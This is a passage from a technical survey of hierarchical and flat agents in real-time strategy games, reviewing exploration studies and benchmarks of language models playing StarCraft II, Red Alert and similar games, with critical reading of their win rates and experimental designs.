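Finally, Nachum and colleagues tried to get the same exploration without a learned upper level. One method, *Explore & Exploit*, trains one flat agent to do the task and another to reach random destinations. The program hands control of the robot to one of them at random for several steps at a time, with a 20% chance of choosing the second, and both agents learn from all the experience. The other method, *Switching Ensemble*, trains five flat agents on the task and hands control to a random one for several steps at a time.

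Explore & Exploit and Switching Ensemble each matched HIRO in three of the four tasks. Explore & Exploit did worse than HIRO when the robot had to push the small block through the maze, and Switching Ensemble did worse when it had to push the large block aside. Both methods usually did better when an agent kept control for several steps than when the program chose an agent at every step.

These methods still kept part of a hierarchy's structure during training, since they had separate policies that each stayed in control for a while. When the researchers merged the policies into one network with several outputs, performance fell. The experiments show that an agent can do without an upper level that learns what to choose, but they don't show that a single policy can explore equally well.

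Nachum and colleagues report that Jong, Hester and Stone reached a similar conclusion about options in 2008, using simpler grid tasks. Exploration was a main benefit there too, but it required specially designed options and a lot of prior knowledge. Most of the remaining gain came from reusing stored experience, which a flat agent can also do.

### Hidden information and opponents

The robot tasks had no opponent and no fog of war. When information is hidden, the current observation is not enough to choose the best action. A flat policy can still be optimal if it receives the whole history, because the history contains everything the agent could know. AlphaStar and OpenAI Five use an LSTM to summarize that history.

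This problem doesn't arise in the main track of the MicroRTS AI competition, where programs see the whole map. An opponent that always responds to a position in the same way is effectively part of the environment, so the argument for a flat policy still holds. An opponent that adapts is harder to handle because it can exploit any predictable strategy, so the agent may need to rush in some games and expand in others.

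An agent doesn't need a strategic level to choose a plan at random and keep to it. The mathematician Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that if a player remembers everything they have seen and done, randomising each action separately can give the same probabilities as choosing a complete plan at random at the start. The flat policy in the earlier rush-or-expand example did this by basing each choice on its previous attacks.

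So neither hidden information nor an opponent makes separate levels necessary in principle, but both make good policies harder to find, because the agent has to learn what to remember and keep practising several strategies. Nachum and colleagues concluded that hierarchy mainly improves exploration. That benefit matters in StarCraft, because an agent that never tries aircraft long enough to use them well has a serious problem, and better exploration would solve it.

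A defender of flat agents can answer that human games, varied opponents and random assignments also solve this problem, as AlphaStar and OpenAI Five showed. Their results prove that an agent can play very well without a learned strategic controller. But neither project reports a two-level agent trained with the same resources, so it remains unclear whether adding such a controller would have achieved the same level of play with less training.

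### Smaller budgets

AlphaStar's league used almost 17,000 TPU chip-days, counting only the main processors, and OpenAI Five trained for ten months. In most comparisons made with less computing power, agents with some form of hierarchy did better. Pang and colleagues' StarCraft agent did clearly worse against the level-7 opponent without its controller. *Comparing Observation and Action Representations for Deep Reinforcement Learning in μRTS* (2019) describes a 2005 study in which Marthi and colleagues' hierarchical learner did significantly better than a flat one in a real-time strategy game.

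*InnateCoder* (2025) describes a microRTS agent made of short programs that work as options. A large pretrained model supplies programs to guide the search for a good combination. The agent won more than 70% of its matches against flat PPO agents on a 16 by 16 map. Both methods used 300 million training steps, which took InnateCoder less than 36 hours on one processor and PPO about three days on a machine with a graphics processor. But InnateCoder started with the pretrained model's knowledge of programming and perhaps of similar games, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of options.

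Leenders and colleagues matched the training of their two agents, so their comparison is closer to a controlled test. The flat agent varied its choice of soldiers with the opponent, while the two-level agent built light soldiers against nearly everyone. The two-level agent's advantage therefore came from training with commands, not from a more flexible strategy. This fits Nachum and colleagues' finding, since random commands may have led the executor to practise situations the flat agent rarely met. Training a flat shadow agent on the executor's games would test this explanation directly.

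Named commands are useful even if they don't make the agent stronger, because people can change them and measure the effect. From the same position against CoacAI, Leenders and colleagues' executor won all eight games when they told it to build light soldiers and lost all eight when they told it to build heavy ones. With a flat policy, researchers would first have to find where the network represents such a choice. Vinyals and colleagues used AlphaStar's z for similar control, fixing it to train 17 test opponents with particular strategies, including early flying units.

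### Decisions that take too long

The argument that a flat policy can be optimal depends on the agent being able to choose an action at every step. AlphaStar and OpenAI Five can do this several times a second. A language model that takes five seconds to answer misses 120 frames of StarCraft, so it cannot control a fight by itself, however good its choices are. A two-level agent can use the slow model for a few strategic decisions and a fast program for everything else. This advantage does not depend on exploration, so Nachum and colleagues' results are not evidence against it.

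The alternative is to train a fast network to imitate the slow decision-maker, as Barriga and colleagues did with Puppet Search. A network trained to imitate a language model could play without it. But the training requires good examples, and in a fast game the language model cannot produce examples of unit control at full speed. Either the game would have to be paused or slowed down while the language model plays, or the network would have to learn unit control through reinforcement learning.

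## How well language models handle strategy and tactics

A strategy game tests a language model only on the decisions that the interface leaves to it. If scripts do the fighting, the score reflects the model's strategy and the scripts' tactics. If the model also directs each squad, it can lose despite a good strategy by handling one battle badly. If the game waits for the model's answer, the model isn't penalized for being slow.

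### Strategy with scripted fighting

*Large Language Models Play StarCraft II* (Ma, Mi and colleagues, 2023) introduces TextStarCraft II, an environment that mostly tests strategy. The model reads a text summary of its resources, units, buildings and research, and any enemies in view. It replies with commands such as training a Stalker, building a Gateway, or sending the army to attack or retreat. Scripts decide where each building goes and which enemy each unit shoots.

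Asking the model for a decision at every step would be slow and expensive, so Ma and colleagues used a method they call *chain of summarization*:

1. At each game step, a set of rules shortens the observation to its main facts. A language model can also do this, but more slowly.
2. After K steps, the program combines the K short versions into one summary.
3. The model describes the situation, guesses the opponent's plan, suggests improvements and lists K commands.
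4. The program puts the commands in a queue and carries out one per step.

The model therefore answers once every K steps, but the last command in the queue relies on information that is about K steps old.

Each model played 20 games against Lv5, always as Protoss against Zerg. GPT-4 Turbo won 12, GPT-3.5 won 11, Gemini Pro won 5, GLM-4 won 4 and Claude 2.1 won 3. The prompt mattered more than the choice between the two GPT models. With a short prompt, GPT-3.5 won 12.5% of its games against Lv4 and none against Lv5. With a prompt that led it through the analysis in step 3, it won 84% against Lv4 and 50% against Lv5, but only 8% against Lv6.

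Beating Lv5 does not take much strategy, however. Ma and colleagues trained a small Qwen model (1.8 billion parameters) on records of GPT-3.5's games without the written reasoning. It won 8 of 20 games, and the models trained this way mostly just built large numbers of stalkers. In real-time games against people, it won all ten against a beginner, five of ten against a Gold league player, and none of twenty against a Grandmaster and a professional. These results are now out of date, since *Hierarchical Expert Prompt for Large-Language-Model* (2025) reports the first defeat of Lv7 in TextStarCraft II.

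### What a memory of past games adds

Wu and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning*, argue that models lose track of their long-term plan because they react to their latest observation. Their agent, EpicStar, plays through an adapted version of TextStarCraft II's interface and has a memory of games won by a rule-based program. The program played 20 games against Lv6 and Lv7 opponents, and Wu and Hu stored 4,592 moments from five that it won, recording the time, the observation and the program's action for each moment.

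During a game, EpicStar looks up the three stored moments from the same game time that most resemble the current position and repeats the action from the closest one. At intervals, it also asks the language model for new actions, which it uses when the memory provides no action. The model's instructions describe the strategy behind the stored moments, which helps keep its suggestions consistent with them.

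The table gives win rates in percent. EpicStar played 40 games for each figure, and the Lv5 figure for chain of summarization comes from the 20 games above.

| Agent | Lv5 | Lv6 |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of summarization, GPT-3.5 | 55 | 8.3 |
| EpicStar, GPT-3.5 | 57.5 | 15 |
| EpicStar, GPT-4o-mini | 67.5 | 30 |
| EpicStar, GPT-4o | 65 | 27.5 |
| EpicStar, stored actions only | 60 | 17.5 |

With GPT-4 Turbo, EpicStar won 15 of 20 games against Lv5, compared with 12 of 20 for chain of summarization. This gain is small for so few games. Wu and Hu took the chain of summarization score from Ma and colleagues, who had used different maps and earlier versions of StarCraft II.

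In the version shown in the last row, EpicStar never queries the model for new actions and only repeats what the rule-based program did. It still won 24 of 40 games against Lv5, as high a rate as GPT-4 Turbo reached with chain of summarization. Adding GPT-4o-mini's suggestions brought three more wins against Lv5 and five more against Lv6, which could be chance. So the memory mainly supplied a competent strategy from another program. It also reduced the agent's use of tokens (pieces of text) from 518,000 to about 75,000 per game.

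The paper's title is too broad for this evidence. Wu and Hu posted the paper in August 2026, but its models range from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o and its usage records date from early 2025. The results are a reason to doubt that those models are good at strategy, but they don't show how well current models plan.

### Giving the model control of the units

*LLM-PySC2* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2024) also lets models make tactical decisions. Its environment gives them the full set of StarCraft II actions, including map coordinates and special abilities, along with text and images. Several copies of a model share the work and send each other messages. A Commander and a Developer make the large decisions about the army and the economy, while combat groups move and fight and a Builder places buildings.

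Researchers can switch off the lower-level agents and let the upper-level ones use simple commands instead, so the same model can play with or without controlling the details. GPT-4o-mini played 12 games at each setting, and the table gives its win rates in percent.

| What the model controls | Lv1 | Lv2 | Lv3 | Lv4 | Lv5 | Lv6 | Lv7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple commands only | 100 | 100 | 92 | 50 | 42 | 8 | 0 |
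| Also movement and fighting | 100 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Also the placing of buildings | 75 | 17 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Against Lv3, the model won 11 of 12 games with simple commands and none when it controlled the fighting. Its economy and production developed the same way in both cases, so the difference in results must have come from the combat orders. In the last row, the Builder often chose dangerous or impossible sites, which held back the whole economy.

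Li, Ni and colleagues also tested separate battles. Each model played 20 games per task, except GPT-3.5, which played 50.

- **Standard battles.** No model won more than half its games in any of six battles. In two of the battles only one model won any games, and in two others no model did. In one battle, three stalkers face three zealots. Stalkers can shoot from a distance, so they should step back as the zealots approach, but the models left them standing and lost every game.
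- **Raids and interceptions.** Results varied with the task. Claude 3 Haiku won 90% of games in which two soldiers had to kill enemy workers, and GPT-4o won 80%. With three flying units and the same aim, no model won more than 10%. GPT-4o stopped an enemy airdrop every time, while GPT-4o-mini never did.
- **A special ability.** Stalkers can learn to teleport a short distance. No model won a single game in the task that required this.
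- **Mixed forces under several agents.** The best win rates in three such tasks were 25%, 0% and 72%. The last came from GPT-3.5, the oldest model.

The models invented actions that were not available, mistook allies for enemies, and used coordinates from the main screen as if they were for the small overview map. The agents also cooperated badly, filling their messages with unimportant or false information and believing the messages they received without checking them.

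All these models date from 2024 or earlier. Newer models make fewer mistakes of some kinds, but a retest in another game found that using a newer model was not enough to make the same design play well.

### Knowing the trick and carrying it out

A model may lose a battle because it has no good plan or because it carries out a good plan badly. *HLSMAC* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides 12 StarCraft II scenarios that help separate these causes. Each is based on one of the Thirty-Six Stratagems, a classical Chinese collection of ruses, and a direct attack usually fails.

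One scenario uses the stratagem "Besiege Wei to rescue Zhao". Fourteen enemy units attack the player's base, and the player's seven zealots are too far away to save it. The solution is to march on the enemy's base, which has no defenders. As soon as the zealots come near, the whole enemy force turns back. Its fast vehicles arrive before its infantry, so the zealots can beat each group separately.

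Four language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, played scenarios in a version of LLM-PySC2 with three different sets of instructions. The shortest set explained the stratagem, a fuller one added the game mechanics, and the fullest also gave the expected solution. Each model tried each scenario three times with each set, for a total of 432 attempts.

Only three attempts succeeded, two by DeepSeek and one by Qwen. Models won just one of the 144 attempts in which their instructions included the expected solution, so their main problem can't have been thinking of the plan.

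The recordings contain clearer examples. In "Shut the door to catch the thief", the player has to lower a barrier to let the enemy in, then raise it behind them. A human expert did each once. GPT-5 lowered the barrier nine seconds into the game, repeated the order a second later, raised it at eleven seconds, lowered it again at fourteen and raised it at sixteen. It never trapped the enemy. In a scenario that calls for a feint in the east and then an attack in the west, Gemini 2.5 Pro started both at once, so the feint had no time to draw anyone away.

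The scenarios are winnable. Hong and colleagues also tested 21 reinforcement learning methods, and the best one won between 82% and 97% of games in the same three scenarios where a language model had won once. But these methods trained for up to two million steps on each map, while the language models had no practice. A win is also weak evidence of understanding the stratagem, since one learned agent won 93% of games in a scenario without using the intended trick.

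Hong and colleagues think some of the failures come from LLM-PySC2 itself, which can lose information both when it turns the position into text and when it turns the model's text back into commands. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro date from 2025, so their successors may do better.

### High-level orders that code carries out

Other tests let the model direct the army but leave the details to fixed code. *From Winning to Understanding* (2026) describes one such benchmark in the real-time strategy game Red Alert. Models may issue only a limited number of orders about the economy or the fighting, at long intervals. The code carries out the same order in the same way for every model, so differences in the results come from the orders.

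Six AI systems played 30-minute matches in three kinds of test. The first changed the style of the rules so that each model faced opponents that played differently. The second had the models play each other and ranked them with chess-style ratings. The third gave a model human instructions during play, such as to surround the enemy or keep fragile units at the back, and measured how well it followed them.

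No system was best at everything, so a single rating would hide their different strengths and weaknesses. Some managed the economy well but coordinated their armies poorly, and following instructions precisely did not guarantee success against an opponent that adapts. Other recorded weaknesses included poor scouting and failure to carry out instructions in full.

Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *RTSGameBench*, used a similar division in Beyond All Reason, a game with larger armies than StarCraft II. The game finds paths and picks targets automatically. It pauses while the model thinks and, in full games, runs for a minute between decisions. Kim and colleagues adapted chain of summarization, the LLM-PySC2 agent and SwarmBrain, another StarCraft II agent from 2024, and ran them all on Gemini 3.7 Flash. The table gives win rates in percent from 30 games against each of three levels of built-in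 opponent. These levels are not comparable with StarCraft II's.

| Player | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of summarization | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| LLM-PySC2 agent | 43 | 0 | 0 |
| SwarmBrain | 80 | 23 | 13 |
| RTSGameAgent | 100 | 43 | 30 |
| Human (10 games) | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The same 2026 model won 17% of games against the easiest opponent with one agent design and 100% with another. Kim and colleagues built RTSGameAgent themselves and adapted its rivals to a game those agents were not made for, so the comparison may exaggerate the gap. The human players won every game using the same interface as the models, so the interface did not prevent good play.

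In RTSGameAgent, the model sorts soldiers into groups and writes a small plan for each, with conditions for moving to the next order, so the group can keep acting between the model's decisions. Against the level 2 opponent, the full agent won 13 of 30 games. It won 4 without the conditional plans, 2 without any group control, and 6 without its memory. Chance could more easily explain the drop without memory than the other two.

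Other models did worse with the same agent. Grok 4.6 won 73% of its games against level 1, and GPT-5.6 Terra won 57%. Grok gathered as many resources as Gemini and kept an army at least as valuable, but its troops were less advanced and destroyed fewer enemies. Every model struggled with more players on the map. Even against the easiest opponents, none won more than 20% of games in which four players each fought alone or three players fought against four.

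### Slow answers, poor spatial information or poor choices

Most of these tests pause until the model answers or a time limit runs out, so they can't measure how much slow answers hurt its play. *Beyond Scaling* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured this in STAR, a war game on a small grid of hexagons, by running it both in turns with unlimited time and in real time. Two of the models come in a "Thinking" version, which reasons at length before it answers, and an "Instruct" version, which answers quickly. These are their win rates in percent.

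| Model | Unlimited time | Real time |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 100 | 21 |
| Kimi K2 Instruct | 14 | 34 |
| Qwen3 30B Thinking | 50 | 42 |
| Qwen3 30B Instruct | 23 | 73 |

The two modes had different sets of opponents, so the columns are not directly comparable. But in both pairs, the version that won more with unlimited time won less in real time. Slow answers caused the Thinking versions' defeats, since they chose better moves than the quick versions when they had enough time. The delay also depends on the computers that run the model. GLM-4.6, which reasons well, came first in the real-time ranking because its provider served it very fast.

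How long a model takes to answer is separate from how often it makes decisions. Pausing Beyond All Reason gives the model unlimited time to answer, but its orders still have to last for the next minute. Because of this gap between decisions, the model won nine fewer games without conditional plans. Better plans would help at any model speed, though faster models could also decide more often.

Poor spatial information explains another group of failures. The clearest cases are the Builder's impossible sites and the mix-up between the two sets of coordinates. Li, Chen and colleagues compared four text-only models with versions that also accept images. Images reduced the share of failed orders that broke a spatial rule, for example from 34% to 8% for Qwen3 30B Instruct. But in three of the four pairs, a larger share of all orders failed with images, mostly for other reasons. For Qwen3 30B Thinking,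 failures rose so much that spatial failures doubled, from about 6% to 12% of all orders. The versions with images also gave fewer orders per game, because processing an image takes time.

In Beyond All Reason, RTSGameAgent won 13 of 30 games against level 2 with images and 6 of 30 without them. This suggests that images help, though the difference could be chance. Models with images can still misread the position. Li, Ni and colleagues' agents mistook allies for enemies despite having both images and text.

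The remaining failures are poor choices. GPT-5 could have left the barrier closed without a better picture of the map, and Gemini 2.5 Pro could have made the feint before the attack without answering faster. Leaving stalkers in place while zealots hit them is also a poor choice, although doing the manoeuvre well would require more frequent decisions than the models could make. In one of Kim and colleagues' small scenarios, the model has advance information about which troops will come in each wave, and the game pauses every three seconds for new orders. At the hardest setting, the best model survived in 13% of its games, compared with 60% for people.

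Many of these poor choices are about what to do first, how long to continue, and when to stop. The models can carry out some tactics. With unlimited time on STAR's small grid, DeepSeek pulled back a badly wounded archer and moved infantry forward to protect it, and Kimi K2 Thinking had three units attack one valuable target together. These manoeuvres need only a few orders at once, whereas the stratagems in HLSMAC need several orders in sequence, and the model has to remember between answers which part of the plan it has already done.

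## Language models that direct other controllers

Language models often carry out good plans badly, so several research groups have them direct another controller instead. In most of the tests above, that controller was fixed code. It can also be a learned policy or a second language model. Both make their own choices, and the result then depends partly on the form of the directive.

A directive can be the name of a skill that the lower level has learned, a plan that lists commands for the next few minutes, or free text that another language model turns into commands. A skill name is hard to misread but leaves out nearly everything about the situation. Free text can include quantities, conditions and reasons, but the second model may misinterpret or omit some of them.

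### Naming a skill

Hösch, Sestini and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games*, tested skill names in a small shooting game they built at Electronic Arts. Two teams of two fight over a zone. A team wins by holding the zone for a total of eight seconds, but it loses half its progress whenever one of its fighters dies. Dead fighters return, health packs restore full health, and the game is a draw if neither team wins within 60 seconds.

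About twice a second, the language model Gemma 3 27B chooses one of four skills for each fighter on its team:

- **Navigate** heads for the zone.
- **Combat** attacks enemies in view.
- **Secure** defends the zone from inside.
- **Retreat** runs for a health pack.

The model answers with just two numbers, and only 16 answers are possible. For example, "1,3" makes one fighter head for the zone and the other defend it.

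Each skill is a small neural network that controls a fighter's movement, jumping and shooting 12.5 times a second, so it acts about six times for every choice by the language model. The researchers trained the four networks separately with PPO, for 10 million steps each, and gave each its own rewards. For example, Retreat earns most from picking up health packs, and Navigate earns nothing for kills.

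The language model's team played against two others. One used a behaviour tree, a set of hand-written rules that a program checks in order of priority. Its fighters retreat if their health is low, otherwise secure the zone if they are in or near it, otherwise fight any enemy in view, and otherwise head for the zone. The other team used a flat policy trained for 30 million steps. Each pair of teams played 1,000 games.

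| Match | First team won (%) | Second team won (%) | Draws (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour tree v language model | 51.5 | 46.4 | 2.1 |
| Language model v flat policy | 67.0 | 19.2 | 13.8 |
| Behaviour tree v flat policy | 72.2 | 16.8 | 11.0 |

Two equally strong teams would produce a gap at least as large as the one in the top row about one time in ten (p = 0.103). The results are also compatible with a true lead for the tree of up to about 11 percentage points, so Hösch and colleagues go too far in calling the tree and the language model "statistically equivalent".

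The flat policy lost most of its games despite winning most of its fights. Its fighters killed 2.07 enemies for each death, compared with 0.90 for the language model's team and 0.41 for the tree's, and the teams with higher ratios did worse overall. People who played against the flat policy noticed that its fighters shot from a distance and seldom entered the zone.

The flat policy's training may explain this. It earned 3 points for a kill and 10 for a win, so four kills were worth more than winning. Its discount factor was 0.99 per step. If it acted as often as the skills did, a win 30 seconds away was worth only about 2% of its full value. OpenAI Five, by contrast, used horizons of several minutes.

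Each flat fighter also received only its own local observations, which did not include its partner's health or the team's progress toward eight seconds. The language model received both, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of having two levels. A fairer test would give the flat policy the same information and a longer horizon. The advantage did not depend on using a language model either, since the behaviour tree had the same information and beat the flat policy by a larger margin than the language model did.

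The language model's prompt contains rules much like the tree's, although Hösch and colleagues argue that the model saves designers from writing rules by hand. Under the prompt's rules, the model may choose Retreat only when a fighter's health is critical, the fighter is outside the zone and a health pack is available. The model must also have one fighter guard the area while the other holds the zone. These rules may be easier to write in English than in code, but the researchers did not test how well the model plays without them.

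The language model did better with people. Fifteen participants played against all three teams, and nine chose the language model's team as the most human-like, compared with five for the flat policy and one for the tree (p = 0.027). Even so, the language model's average rating for human-likeness was only 2.8 out of 5. It won 23 of 90 games against people, while the tree won 12 and the flat policy won one. Several participants complained that the tree's fighters always went for health at the same point. People may have learned to exploit such fixed habits, though results from 15 people are modest evidence for this.

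Hösch and colleagues suggest several reasons why the language model did not beat the tree. A skill name cannot specify which enemy to attack or which route to take. The model also lacks information about how well a skill is working, and it sometimes switched too early. A switch can leave the new skill in a situation that did not occur in its training.

### Merging several plans

HIMA, a StarCraft II agent described in *Society of Mind Meets Real-Time Strategy* (Ahn, Kim and Choi, 2025), uses a much longer directive. Three small language models each propose a list of commands, such as training workers or building a Gateway, for the next three minutes. A larger model, the planner, combines the proposals into one list.

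The small models learned from recordings of professional players. Ahn and colleagues sorted the games by the armies that the winners built. The Protoss groups were armies that mixed aircraft with large walking machines, armies based on zealots and other ground troops, and armies made up almost entirely of heavy aircraft. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each group to predict what the professional would do next. The training examples also include a short explanation of the moves, which GPT-4o-mini wrote afterwards.

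The small models receive no information about the enemy. The planner, usually GPT-4o-mini, does, and it works in four stages:

1. It assesses the position, including any visible enemies.
2. It compares the proposals and uses their explanations to settle disagreements.
3. It forms a single strategy.
4. It divides the strategy into immediate, short-term and long-term actions and writes the final list.

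Code carries out the list, and fixed rules control scouting and attacks. If a command fails, the reason goes into the planner's next prompt. If more than ten enemy units come into view, the planner discards the plan and requests new proposals.

In one example, an order for a Carrier, a heavy aircraft, had failed because the player had no Fleet Beacon, the building Carriers require. The planner put a Fleet Beacon at the top of the new list and then copied one model's proposal almost command for command, so it corrected one plan more than it merged several.

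Playing Protoss against Zerg, HIMA won 82% of 50 games against Lv7 and 68% against Lv8, which cheats by seeing the whole map. It also won all ten games against each of three earlier language-model agents, including chain of summarization. It did much worse with the other two races, winning 0% to 14% of its games against Lv7 as Zerg and 0% to 10% as Terran, depending on the opponent's race. Ahn and colleagues think Terran armies need more careful control of individual units, which the plans do not cover.

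The next table shows HIMA's win rate in percent by number of small models, again as Protoss against Zerg. Each figure for three models comes from 50 games, and each of the others comes from 20.

| Version | Lv6 | Lv7 | Lv8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 7-billion-parameter model, no planner | 25 | 15 | 0 |
| One 7-billion-parameter model and planner | 35 | 20 | 10 |
| Two models and planner | 55 | 20 | 10 |
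| Three models and planner | 84 | 82 | 68 |
| Five models and planner | 80 | 75 | 60 |

Adding a planner to one model brought only one more win in 20 games against Lv7, so most of the improvement came with the extra proposals. But more proposals were not enough by themselves. When Ahn and colleagues grouped the training games by opening strategy instead of by army, the agent won no games against Lv7. When they grouped them by how fast players advanced their technology, it won 40%.

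Oddly, adding a second model did not raise the win rate against Lv7, but adding a third raised it by 62 points. Dividing the games into three groups may have isolated an army that happens to beat the built-in Zerg player. If so, a single specialist might do nearly as well as all three. Testing each one alone with the planner would settle this.

The results also depended on the planner. With GPT-4o as the planner, the same three small models won 18 of 20 games against Lv7. With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, they won three, no better than a single imitation model without a planner. Replacing the small models with others of similar size made almost no difference. Good proposals therefore help only if the planner can choose well among them. The win rate was highest with plans of three to four minutes.

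### Writing to another model

*SwarmBrain* (Shao, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early agent in which one language model writes instructions for another. One GPT-3.5 model writes a strategy for the Zerg in ordinary sentences, and a second translates it into commands such as "(Zergling, A1)->(Attack)->(B1)", which sends the zerglings at base A1 to attack B1. The researchers first had the model address each zergling by number, but it controlled them poorly, so they switched to group orders.

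Simple rules control the units' immediate reactions. Workers fight back against up to three enemy marines and flee from a larger group. When a few zerglings are attacked away from their base, they retreat toward friendly troops, even if the model has sent them to attack.

SwarmBrain played 30 games against Terran at each difficulty level, all on one map. It won every game against Lv1 to Lv4 and 23 against Lv5. Shao and colleagues blamed two of the seven defeats on poor economic decisions and two on the wrong choice of army. In the other three, the code did not carry out the model's commands correctly.

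StarEvolve, the agent in *SC2Arena and StarEvolve*, checks for errors at both levels. Its planner writes commands such as "Build a Barracks", and its executor, also a language model, turns them into the game's format by naming a unit, an action and sometimes a target. Each has a verifier that returns errors for correction, up to three times. The planner's verifier is a language model with a list of rules, while the executor's is ordinary code that checks the format, the cost and whether the target exists.

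In one example, the agent had 175 minerals, and the planner ordered a stalker and a zealot. The verifier objected that they would cost 275. It had mistakenly added the stalker's gas to the mineral cost, which was 225, but the agent still could not afford both. The verifier also asked for a Pylon, a building that lets a Protoss player support more units.

The executor received a plan that called for a Pylon and a Zealot, which together cost 200 minerals. Its written reasoning mentioned the shortage of 25 minerals, but the executor issued both orders anyway, and the code rejected them.

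The researchers used a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, to test what each part adds. Each version played 60 games against Lv7, with both sides playing the same race in each game.

| Version | Games won (%) | Valid decisions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Planner and verifiers | 55.0 | 48.0 |
| Verifiers only | 40.0 | 50.6 |
| Planner only | 36.7 | 18.6 |
| Neither | 1.7 | 20.8 |

The verifiers more than doubled the share of decisions that the game could carry out. The planner did not increase that share, but it raised the number of wins from 1 to 22 without verifiers and from 24 to 33 with them, though the second difference could be chance. The planner probably helps the agent choose more useful commands. But it also lets the model reason about the position an extra time, and some of the gain may come from this extra reasoning rather than from separating strategy from execution.

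People supplied some of StarEvolve's strategy, including a rule that the enemy will attack at three minutes and that the planner should start producing many soldiers by 2:30. Scripts also assign workers to resources and make soldiers attack automatically. The map is only 48 squares across, so the win rates are not comparable with HIMA's.

Training improved the communication between the levels. The researchers fine-tuned the model on 2,396 examples from 72 winning games, choosing examples in which the economy and army grew well over the next 30 seconds. The examples covered the work of the planner, its verifier and the executor. After training, the win rate against Lv7 rose from 55% to 73%, and the share of valid decisions rose from 48% to 85%.

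*STRATA* provides more direct evidence that better directives can help when the lower level stays the same. In slightly simplified notation, its strategic agent computes

(d_L, d_T) = π_S(o_S, C)

Here d_L and d_T are the directives for the logistics and tactical agents, o_S is what the strategic agent observes, and C is a small set of "experience cards" with advice from earlier games. A separate agent wrote and revised these cards over 80 matches of Red Alert, and only the strategic agent receives them.

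With the cards, the system won all ten test games against a built-in opponent, compared with three of ten without them. The other agents and the underlying language model were the same, so the improvement must have come through the directives. But the training and test games all used the same map and random seed, so the cards may contain advice that works only in that setting.

### What a directive can express and what the lower level can ignore

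One of *STRATA*'s cards gives an example directive that no skill name could express. The logistics agent must order a small group of soldiers, such as three with rifles and three with rockets, keep at least 500 in cash afterwards, and stop if cash falls below 300. It still chooses the production sequence. The table compares this freedom with that of the other systems.

| System | What a directive can specify | What the lower level decides or can ignore |
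|---|---|---|
| Electronic Arts game | one of four skills for each fighter | the route, the target and every movement |
| HIMA | what to build, train and research, and in what order | how to attack and scout; it also skips commands that are not yet possible |
| SwarmBrain | a group, an action and a place | reflexes can override an attack order |
| StarEvolve | almost any command in words, including units and targets | it can drop tasks that it cannot finish or afford |
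| *STRATA* | priorities, quantities and conditions for each agent | the order of construction, and whether to defend or counterattack |

StarEvolve's executor is explicitly allowed to ignore a task that it cannot finish. If resources are short, it is instructed to complete only the most important part. This keeps one impossible order from blocking the others, but the executor then makes part of the strategic decision by choosing what to leave out.

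A skill network cannot refuse a directive in this way, but the directive can still have no effect on its actions. In the notation used earlier, π_T(a | s, z) is then the same for every z, as it was with Leenders and colleagues' posture commands. A win rate would not reveal this problem, because an agent can win without following its directives. Researchers need a direct test, such as changing one command in the middle of a game, as Leenders and colleagues did.

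### When the orders come from people

A language model can also pass on a person's orders. *Adaptive Command* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) let StarCraft II players discuss strategy aloud with a language model while a behaviour tree helped to play the game. In one game, a player asked for an army of aircraft, and the model suggested two suitable types. Later the player asked whether to build some ground troops too, and the model advised keeping a small force. The system changes the tree only after the player approves a suggestion. Players can still control everything with the mouse and keyboard.

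Twelve people each played three games with the system and three without it, as Zerg against a Protoss opponent at Lv6. On a scale of 1 to 5, the research team rated how well the system followed instructions, and the players rated how helpful it was.

| Players | Won without it (%) | Won with it (%) | Followed instructions | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 novices | 0 | 42 | 4.1 | 4.7 |
| 4 intermediate players | 58 | 75 | 4.4 | 4.2 |
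| 4 experts | 100 | 100 | 2.8 | 3.1 |

The novices won five of twelve games with the system and none without it. But the behaviour tree can run much of the game, so the tree might have won some of those games without their instructions. A third set of games, with the tree playing alone, would show how much the conversation added. The intermediate players won only two more games with the system, which could easily be chance.

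The experts already won every game, so their win rate could not improve. Their low score for instruction following is more informative. Ma and colleagues suggest that experts give more sophisticated orders, which the system has trouble carrying out. A better language model might understand those orders, but the tree can perform only the behaviours its designers wrote. If an expert asks for a manoeuvre the tree lacks, the model can at best choose the nearest available behaviour or tell the player that the order is impossible.

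## Delay, commitment and replanning between the levels

An order that the lower level can carry out may still fail because it arrives after the situation has changed or because the agent drops it too soon. Both problems get worse when a language model makes the plans, since it may take half a minute to write one while the game keeps running, and its next plan may contradict the last.

### Saving for a second base

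A Protoss player who wants a second base in StarCraft II has to build a Nexus, which costs 400 minerals. A zealot costs 100. Suppose minerals come in at ten a second. A controller that buys a zealot whenever it can will never have more than 100 minerals, so it will never get the second base, even though each zealot is a reasonable purchase on its own. To get the Nexus, it must buy nothing for 40 seconds, although it could afford a zealot for the last 30 of them.

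*JEV-Star* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) records a game in which this happened. The fast controller, JEV, is a commercial model that picks one option from a list instead of writing text. At most once a second, it receives a summary of the game and a list of high-level commands the player can carry out and afford at that moment. Ordinary code then handles details such as where a building goes.

JEV played alone against Lv2, one of the easiest built-in opponents, and had not won when the 20-minute limit ran out. It had trained 68 workers but never built a second base. That requires a Nexus, which costs 400 minerals, and JEV never had more than 335 at any request, so the Nexus never appeared on its list. JEV chose to wait in 78% of its decisions, but it always bought something cheaper before it had saved enough.

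### Making a plan last

Ma and colleagues then added a planner, GPT-6 Astra. In slightly simplified notation, the two models work as follows:

z_k = GPT-6(x at time s_k, z_{k−1})

a_t = JEV(x_t, z_k, A_t), for t_k ≤ t < t_{k+1}

Here x is the summary of the game, z_k is the current plan and A_t is the list of available commands. GPT-6 makes each new plan from the summary at time s_k and its previous plan. The new plan takes effect at t_k, when GPT-6's answer has arrived and passed a check. JEV then uses that plan and the latest summary until the next plan replaces it.

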